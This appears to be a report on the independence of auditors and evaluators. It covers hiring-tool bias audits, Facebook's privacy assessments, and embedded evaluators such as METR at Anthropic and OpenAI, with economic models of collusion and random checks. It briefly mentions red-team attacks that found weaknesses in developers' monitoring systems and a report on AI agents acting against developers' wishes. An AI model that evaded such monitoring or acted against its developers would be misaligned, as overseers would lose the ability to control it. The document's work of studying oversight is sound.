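Few employers publish audits of their hiring software or notices to candidates about it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students spent up to 30 minutes searching the website of each of 267 employers with open jobs in the city, and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They gathered 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

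Employers whose reports are missing may still have complied with the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports. An employer can say that a recruiter makes the real decision, and an outsider can hardly check this claim.

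Most of the published audits in the student study showed selection rates above the 80 per cent threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Consumer Reports mentions other research suggesting that many tools fall below it. If employers with poor results keep them private, the public record will look favourable even when every auditor is honest.

A first violation of New York City's Local Law 144 carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year could cost more than half a million dollars, but only if someone notices the violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The responsible city department had found one potential violation among 32 companies.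 The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number of companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants often do not know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The city has promised changes. Capture of auditors is a minor problem by comparison, because most employers have not published an audit.

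### HireVue and pymetrics

Before New York's law took effect, some vendors of hiring software voluntarily paid for audits, but they used the word "audit" for different things. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) describes one vendor that hired computer scientists to test its engineering, another that hired consultancies, and a third that had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for offensive language.

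Two audits from 2020 show how much the contract matters. HireVue, which sells video interviews and online games that assess applicants, hired ORCAA, data scientist Cathy O'Neil's consultancy. Its competitor pymetrics hired researchers at Northeastern University.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One use of its ready-made assessments, for early-career applicants | Whether its screening software applies the 80 per cent rule |
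| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Source code, documents and the data from one completed client project |
| Payment | By HireVue to a consultancy | A grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings |
| Publication | By HireVue, to readers who accepted a legal agreement | By the auditors, whatever the result, except for trade secrets |

When Wilson, Mislove and colleagues audited pymetrics for *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, they did not tell the company which tests they planned. They fed its software manipulated data to try to get a biased model approved, but failed. They also published their contract and budget. If they found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before they could discuss it in public.

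Even so, pymetrics influenced what the audit could find. Wilson and colleagues agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of fairness measure or to examine combined groups such as Black men, and they did not test whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. The public report omits one section at the company's request. The researchers also co-wrote a peer-reviewed paper on the audit with pymetrics staff, which gave both sides an interest in a good working relationship. The researchers disclose the limits on the audit's scope, so a careful reader can tell what passing it means.

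ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) also acknowledges that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that the company had made the agreed improvements.

The audit did prompt a useful analysis of why HireVue's software passed some video answers to a human reviewer instead of scoring them. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap between ethnic groups in how often candidates were sent to a reviewer. ORCAA's report does not say whether this improved anyone's chances of getting the job.

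Alex Engler, in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, notes that the more thorough of the two audits came from academics with other sources of income, and the other from a firm that depends on selling audits. This is consistent with capture, but two audits are too few to establish it. The auditors also used different methods. HireVue told The Markup that it had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affects people.

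### Audits as publicity

ORCAA wrote that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to the ready-made assessments it had examined. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so that the sentence appeared to cover HireVue's assessments in general. In the next sentence, HireVue mentioned early-career hiring but called it "a representative use case".

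Critics accused HireVue of a publicity stunt. The company replied that it had made the report public and specified the scope, and its chief executive denied misrepresenting the results (The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021). ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, linked such disputes to the lack of legal standards (VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*).

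An auditor who objects to a client's press release can do little if the contract forbids public comment. The Markup reports that audit reports are almost always subject to nondisclosure agreements, and O'Neil said she could not comment on the HireVue audit. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, had turned down work when clients demanded to review the audit before publication. A new firm with few clients may find it harder to refuse such work.

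Many companies avoid audits. Lawyers have told O'Neil that if an audit found a problem their company could not fix, the company could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. She said this was the most common reason she was not hired for an audit. Voluntary audits therefore probably over-represent companies that expect to do well, so even an incorruptible auditor would report mostly favourable results.

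Companies also use legally required audits as advertising. In 2023, before its Local Law 144 audit had produced any results, HireVue called the audit its "latest proactive step". Harver, which now owns pymetrics, told candidates that an audit by BABL AI showed compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". The law sets no pass mark, so compliance does not ensure that a tool is unbiased, although the reported ratios may well have been good.

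### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook had to pay for outside assessments long before the DSA. In 2012 it settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to have its privacy programme assessed every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

In two consecutive reports, covering February 2013 to February 2015 and February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During the first period, a personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used it. Its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from press reports in December 2015, during the second period, but the scandal did not break until March 2018.

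PwC could reply that it had done what the order required. An assessor had to describe the controls Facebook had chosen and judge whether they suited the company and worked as intended. Checking those controls would not necessarily reveal that an outside developer had broken Facebook's rules by giving data to someone else. But Facebook had allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, and a more demanding assessor could have asked how the company enforced its limits on developers' use of that data.

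PwC had found a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. It examined Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its rules. The public version of the assessment left out this finding, which The New York Times reported in 2018. PwC still gave the privacy programme a favourable overall opinion. The firm had the skill to find the weakness, but the order let it approve the programme anyway. The published record does not show whether the wish to keep Facebook as a client influenced the overall opinion.

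The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and tightened the rules. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

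## Outside evaluators of the most capable AI models

An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer has no contract to lose, but it still depends on the developer for access to its models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) accepts no money from AI companies and has repeatedly criticised their safety work in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have made it an embedded evaluator. Critics still doubt its independence because it needs the companies' cooperation and because its staff and donors belong to the same small community as the companies' employees.

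### What access is worth

The developer decides which models an evaluator sees, how early it sees them, and which internal documents it gets. The developer can also limit the time for testing without refusing a test outright. In April 2025 METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Developers usually supply the computing as well. They charge customers by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word, but often give evaluators tokens for free.

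The calculation for paid auditors also works for unpaid evaluators if the value of access takes the place of the client's fees. An evaluator that thinks only of its own budget gains from softening a finding if

*Δ* × *V* > *π* × *R*

where *Δ* is now the added risk of losing access after a harsh report and *V* the value of that access. As before, *π* is the chance of exposure and *R* the loss it would cause.

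Suppose an evaluator's donors would give 2 million a year less if a developer denied it access, and a harsh report raises the risk of that by 20 percentage points. Softening the report then saves an expected 400,000 a year. Suppose also that donors would withdraw 6 million a year if they found out. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss from softening is 600,000 a year, so the evaluator is financially better off reporting honestly. With a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss is 300,000, so it is better off softening the report.

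Letting a developer redact an evaluator's report before publication can make unsound conclusions harder to expose, because readers cannot compare them with the removed evidence. But a developer that could not redact anything would probably show evaluators much less.

Unlike drivers who bring a car to an emissions test, donors usually want to hear about faults, which keeps *R* high. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI has few alternatives, whereas an accounting firm that loses one of its 20 clients can look for another.

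### Who pays the evaluators

| Evaluator | Where its money comes from | A possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Free tokens from developers; some donors have invested in Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Started in 2023 on charitable grants, some from Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's main donors have invested in Anthropic |
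| Transluce | A nonprofit that relies on donations | A co-author of one of its reports on AI models had earlier consulted for OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Venture capital | Anthropic bought shares in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain |

METR is the best funded of the nonprofits, judging by its August 2026 announcement, listed in METR's *Updates*, of about $71 million in commitments raised in six months. Because donations free it from relying on fees, METR can risk annoying a developer. But it plans to spend the money partly on assessing companies' risks, testing their monitoring systems and investigating incidents, and much of that work needs the companies' cooperation, including access.

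METR says on its website that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule as stated does not cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it.

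Such donors are unlikely to interfere with a particular report, but they influence which evaluators exist. If they prefer groups that work with companies to groups that campaign against them, the field can lean towards the companies even if every report is honest. But many of these donors give because they fear AI, and they might be disappointed by an evaluator that never found any problems.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that led the round, is also a large investor in Anthropic. If these shareholders have any influence, it would favour a harsh report on OpenAI, so an evaluator's bias does not necessarily help the company under review.

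The UK AI Security Institute doesn't have to raise money from donors or sell anything, but it has depended on developers' consent for access because the government set it up in 2023 without the legal power to demand it. A damning report on Anthropic or OpenAI would also be awkward for the institute's minister, because the British government signed agreements with both companies in 2025 on using their technology in public services. Public funding doesn't stop staff from moving between evaluators and developers either. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the institute in 2024 to lead its research, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

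### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting in outside evaluators, whom he compared to bank supervisors. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

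| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Close to an employee's access, for risk assessments | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | By METR | By each assessor independently |
| The company's rights over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

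*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes a promise that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. This removes the crudest form of control, but a company can still influence a report by limiting its scope. If the agreement covers only monitoring systems, an assessor who is free to publish still won't report that the company shortened its tests. Readers therefore need to know what the agreement leaves out, as they would with an audit contract.

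Delaying publication matters most when a launch is close. Holding back a study of long-term trends for three weeks does little harm, but the same delay to a warning about a model due out next week would mean the warning arrived after the release. OpenAI can only request a delay, which suggests that an assessor may refuse, but an assessor that hopes to be part of OpenAI's second phase has a reason to agree.

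No law requires either arrangement, so a company could end one or not renew it. Anthropic and other developers have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that pledge and still replace a critical evaluator with a milder one, as X did with its platform auditor. Publicity offers some protection. If METR stopped working with Anthropic soon after a harsh report, journalists would ask why. OpenAI could drop one of its four assessors more quietly, but it is also harder to hide a problem from all four.

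Anthropic lists independence as one of the qualities a good evaluator needs, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team meets the financial requirement better than the operational one, since it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's machines. The company's other evaluators include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. They get less access and narrower publishing rights than METR.

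Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has also had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, does not depend on Anthropic, but the managers whose careers rest on that partnership might.

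### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports based on its work inside Anthropic. The main one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If AI systems help build better ones, AI could advance faster than efforts to make it safe.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

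METR's work took about 28 person-weeks and included interviews with fewer than 1% of Anthropic's employees. A small team relies more on what the company chooses to show it, because it has less time to look for what the company did not mention. The small scale of the work is little evidence of whether METR was willing to criticise Anthropic.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. Nobody would expect an evaluator to pay for the model use that testing requires. But data analysis is ordinary office work, so using the tokens for it saved METR money. METR describes the free tokens it receives from developers as "significant" on its website but gives no value for them. A figure would help outsiders judge how much they matter.

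METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests.

| Way of measuring | Rate of improvement compared with before |
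|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The results were so uncertain that an evaluator could have reported only the number a developer preferred without writing anything false. Because METR published the whole range, readers have less reason to suspect that it chose a convenient figure.

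However, it is unclear which figure Anthropic would have preferred, since a high one might impress investors but alarm regulators. A report that Anthropic is speeding up is therefore weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks.

Anthropic's own account shows more clearly where the two disagreed. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version of that report, in which the company was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

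METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was therefore true of that indicator by 0.03. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could make this criticism only because it had seen the private version, and an evaluator determined to please Anthropic would have left it out.

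#### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the report. METR could say publicly whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

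Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, because a report on how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information its competitors would want. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic can tell which happened here.

Redactions on this scale are unusual for METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the report left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The difference may be due to the subject, since that report was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, which gives away fewer trade secrets.

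The redactions do not show that Anthropic influenced METR's conclusions, and METR's right to disclose them worked as intended, since readers know that evidence was removed. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in accountants, so an evaluator's friendships and job prospects matter more when readers cannot see the evidence.

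#### The early warning threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from these models were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This was less welcome to Anthropic than a high estimate of its speed. A company that sets itself a warning threshold has an interest in not having crossed it, because doing so invites demands for more precautions. METR's disagreement on this point is evidence of its independence.

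A sceptic could answer that METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most. Platform auditors also criticised their clients on many details but abstained on the central questions. Unlike them, METR answered the central question, and an honest evaluator would have given the same answer if the risks really were low. Outsiders could tell deference from honest agreement if they could see the evidence. In this companion review, METR says it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

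### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, has tried to define what an independent evaluation requires. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its arrangement with METR, the forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter sets out five conditions:

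- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Developers must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should also be able to talk to the company's board directly.
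- Companies must not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators need to be confident that their funding would continue after such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, with exceptions for sensitive data such as customers' information.

The November assessment met some of these conditions better than others. METR kept its own conclusions and described the redactions, but it had less access than a senior employee, and readers never saw most of the key evidence. The letter allows redactions for critical intellectual property interests, among other reasons, through a time-limited process. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions could qualify. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

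Several signatories run or work for evaluators, including the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity. They know from experience how a developer can obstruct a test, but they also stand to gain if every developer has to admit evaluators and evaluators have guaranteed funding.

The letter also refers to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. It ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside a report. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

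### Job offers, old employers and donors

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026). One item on the checklist concerns whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well, and PNAS asks about the previous four years.

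Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was reportedly in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, because job talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have made the talks public itself. On this account, the fault lies in the checklist, which doesn't cover job talks, rather than in any concealment by METR.

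Readers can learn from a disclosure that there was a conflict, but not how much it affected the report. In a team equal to two and a half full-time people, one person's judgement can influence the report a lot. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), contains a sensible test for such cases. METR should record each conflict and what the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Many outsiders probably would if the person had decided how to interpret the redacted evidence, but not if the person had only tidied a data set.

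The money at stake can be large compared with a nonprofit salary. Suppose a developer would pay an evaluator's employee 600,000 a year more than they earn now, and a harsh report would cut their chance of an offer from 10 to 5 per cent. The harsh report would then cost the employee 30,000 a year on average. A harsh report could also improve the chance of an offer, because a developer's safety team may want to hire whoever found the most serious fault. An evaluator could avoid the problem by taking employees off the team that assesses a developer once they start talking to that developer about a job.

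Bak-Coleman also objects to a METR researcher who worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, soon after leaving OpenAI, and to the consultant who later co-wrote Transluce's report. Former insiders know where a company's problems are and which explanations to distrust, so banning them would weaken evaluations. Asking about their last few years of work would add one line to a form, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could already cover this work if evaluators read that duty broadly.

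Asking about past jobs would not address another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that the hope of future access can affect what an evaluator writes today. Every evaluator has that hope, so readers would soon learn nothing from a disclosure of it in every report. Evaluators also can't remove the conflict themselves, because developers control access.

Bak-Coleman's last criticism is that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Billionaires who invest in those companies also fund charities that create evaluators. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil investors funding a charity that creates an evaluator of oil companies. Putting a charity between the investors and the evaluator would reassure few people.

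Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. They then no longer profit personally, but the charity still has more to give away if the shares rise. The comparison with oil is also weaker because oil companies funded research that cast doubt on climate change, whereas many of these donors backed AI safety research when few others took it seriously. Their motives may be better, but readers can judge the effect of a donor's holdings only if they know about them. Some of this information may be confidential, since METR's (2026) system for protecting secrets covers funding and relationships with AI companies, with six levels from public to tightly restricted. Some of that secrecy protects developers' unreleased models and need not extend to donors' shares.

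### SE Gyges on METR and Anthropic

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a plain no. The essay appeared in September 2026, soon after Amodei proposed METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and a month before Anthropic announced the terms. SE Gyges holds that METR was never independent, and so does not call it captured.

METR admits that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also worked in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit, and that such ties matter just as much among the auditor's managers. People find it harder to write something damaging about a friend's work. Friends may also tell an evaluator things they wouldn't tell a stranger, but readers of a report can't tell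 which effect was stronger.

Such ties can also make a developer suspicious. Ryan Greenblatt, whose chats with the three dismissed researchers drew OpenAI's attention, has since joined METR.

SE Gyges then traces the money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It funded the research centre that METR split off from in 2023. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. SE Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits that this can't be proved. Even if it was, METR could probably manage without it, since $10 million is about a seventh of what METR said in August it had raised in six months.

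SE Gyges argued that METR, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, was too small even to record what the company was doing. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. If METR's six people at Anthropic are all technical, they make up almost a quarter of that number, and METR also has to cover OpenAI. A team of that size can investigate a few questions well but cannot watch everything, so a developer that cites it as proof of general supervision would be claiming too much. METR used to insist that it was not an auditor and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

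SE Gyges considers METR's revocable access the least serious of these objections, although it may be the hardest to answer. METR can publish what it finds but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, and SE Gyges argues that METR's staff know the company can throw them out if they don't "play nice".

METR's record so far suggests that it has not been especially lenient. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR made public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because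 people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before instead of retaliating. OpenAI also let METR in as an embedded assessor in November, only weeks after METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Being seen to tolerate METR's criticism may help both companies more than the criticism hurts them, since neither the May review nor the reports on monitoring is known to have delayed a launch. METR's findings have not yet blocked or delayed the release of a finished model in any publicly known case.

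## How the incentives of internal and external overseers differ

Unlike METR, US bank examiners work for an agency that can order a company to change, but they normally can't publish what they find. The table compares both with a developer's own safety staff and an auditor paid by the client.

| | Employee | Client-paid auditor | Embedded evaluator | Government examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | The audited company | Donors, investors or the developer | The government, often from compulsory fees on the industry |
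| What a negative finding can cost | Job, promotion, unvested shares | The next contract and any other business with the client | Access to the developer, or a job there | A quarrel with superiors, or a later job in the industry |
| What the overseer can see | Almost everything in their own area, including informal talk | What the contract covers | Nearly what an employee sees, within an agreed scope | Whatever the law lets the agency demand |
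| What the overseer can publish | Very little without permission | What the contract allows or the law requires | Their own conclusions, minus redactions | Banks: almost nothing. Nuclear plants: most inspection reports |
| Who can end the role | The employer | The client | The developer | The agency or the legislature |

The last column describes banks and nuclear plants because the US government has no examiners permanently stationed at AI developers. Laws can also strengthen the other positions. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These developers will still be able to replace an auditor they dislike.

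### Knowledge and independence

Employees know things that a request for documents would not reveal, such as which test their team dropped in the week before a launch. An outsider can only ask for records they suspect exist. But employees learn these things by working for years alongside people whose goodwill they need, and needing that goodwill makes them reluctant to report what they know.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would find 80 per cent of serious faults and report 40 per cent of those, while an outsider with little access would find 30 per cent and report 95 per cent of those. The employee would report about 32 per cent of all serious faults and the outsider about 29 per cent. An embedded evaluator who found 60 per cent and reported 70 per cent of those would do better than either, at 42 per cent. But if friendships and hopes of future access cut the embedded evaluator's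 reporting rate to 45 per cent, the total would fall to 27 per cent, below the outsider's.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to employees directly. The company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture therefore has its investment at stake, as well as its fees, if developers decide that embedded evaluators are a nuisance.

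Access also does not guarantee reliable evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades several aspects of an AI audit from 0 to 3. For control of the auditor, a self-review scores 0, a review by a second team under the same managers scores 1, and a review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays scores 2. A score of 3 requires that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable access. METR would fall between 2 and 3, because Anthropic does not pay it but can withdraw its access.

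Another scale grades evidence by who could have altered it, and logs that the company controls score 1. An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any scale, so even a government examiner's audit would score 1 if it relied on such logs. The rule is strict, because an honest examiner can learn a lot from imperfect records, but independence does little to keep an examiner from being misled by a log that someone edited beforehand.

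### How supervisors come to side with the people they supervise

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) gives the classic account of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. In the paper, a factory owner can see how many parts a worker delivers but not how many are faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner.

If the owner can see all payments between the three, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest. The engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faulty parts. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain from hiding the faults, because the worker keeps the full wage and shares the benefit with the engineer. In this example, the owner learns nothing from the engineer's reports under any contract, and might as well not hire an engineer.

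Tirole points out that this is an extreme case. If the owner later observes something related to the parts' true quality, such as customer complaints, the engineer's pay can depend on it. Similarly, the bonus of someone testing an AI model could depend on faults that appear after launch, although some of the worst faults may be too rare to appear in time to affect it.

The secret reward is usually something other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. At an AI developer, a product manager might support a helpful tester's promotion, or the company might invite a lenient evaluator back. Nobody has to propose a deal if both sides expect the favour to be returned, and long relationships make this expectation more reliable. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations use consulting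 firms and why governments move civil servants between posts.

If a tester would get a favour worth 10 for hiding a finding, the company's board could pay the tester more than 10 for reporting it. But the reward would also encourage testers to exaggerate, so the board would have to require evidence that is hard to fake.

### Random checks from outside

A cheaper solution may be to have an outsider check some of the insider's work. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), shareholders can use an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. Shareholders may do best to rely on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

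A simplified case shows how often the outsider has to come. Suppose that a manager and an internal tester hide a finding. This is worth 10 to the two of them together if it stays hidden and costs them 40 if an outside check exposes it. If the chance of a check is *p*, their expected gain is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50 × *p*

This is negative once *p* exceeds 0.2, so checking slightly more than one case in five makes hiding unprofitable. If each outside check costs 30, the company spends an average of just over 6 per case, instead of the 30 it would spend to check every case, and still benefits from the insider's knowledge.

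The calculation assumes that the outside checker is honest and able to find the problem. If the checker finds only half of the hidden problems, the company has to check more than 40 per cent of cases. If the checker finds fewer than one in five, even checking every case is not enough. The calculation also assumes that the colluders do not know which cases the outsider will check. If an evaluator always examines the same model tests, colluders can hide problems anywhere else.

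A heavier penalty for concealment reduces the number of checks the company needs. If the penalty for exposure is 90 instead of 40, checking just over 10 per cent of cases is enough. A heavier penalty for the fault itself can have the opposite effect, because it gives the manager more reason to hide the fault. Kofman and Lawarree explain that, in the model, a manager who faces a harsher punishment can offer the auditor a larger bribe. If hiding the finding were worth 20 and the penalty for exposure were still 40, the company would need to check more than a third of cases. A developer that punishes teams for every fault in their models therefore makes its testers' silence more valuable to those teams.

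Random checks also have to continue when they find nothing. If they deter all concealment, no check will find anything, and the company may stop them to save money. Insiders who expect this can go back to hiding findings. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) show that when nobody commits to audits in advance, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, even if the penalties for fraud are very stiff. Voluntary agreements with AI evaluators are open to the same problem, because a developer can end them after a few years without findings.

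### What happened with bank examiners

US agencies station examiners at the largest banks, and Amodei cited this practice as the precedent for embedded evaluators. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can demand records and impose fines. According to SE Gyges, Amodei is making a serious mistake if he believes METR could check Anthropic the way a government regulator checks a bank.

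Even with these powers, examiners can become too deferential. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commissioned a study from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. Beim (2014) told the Senate that an earlier study for the bank had been well received and had affected how it conducted examinations.

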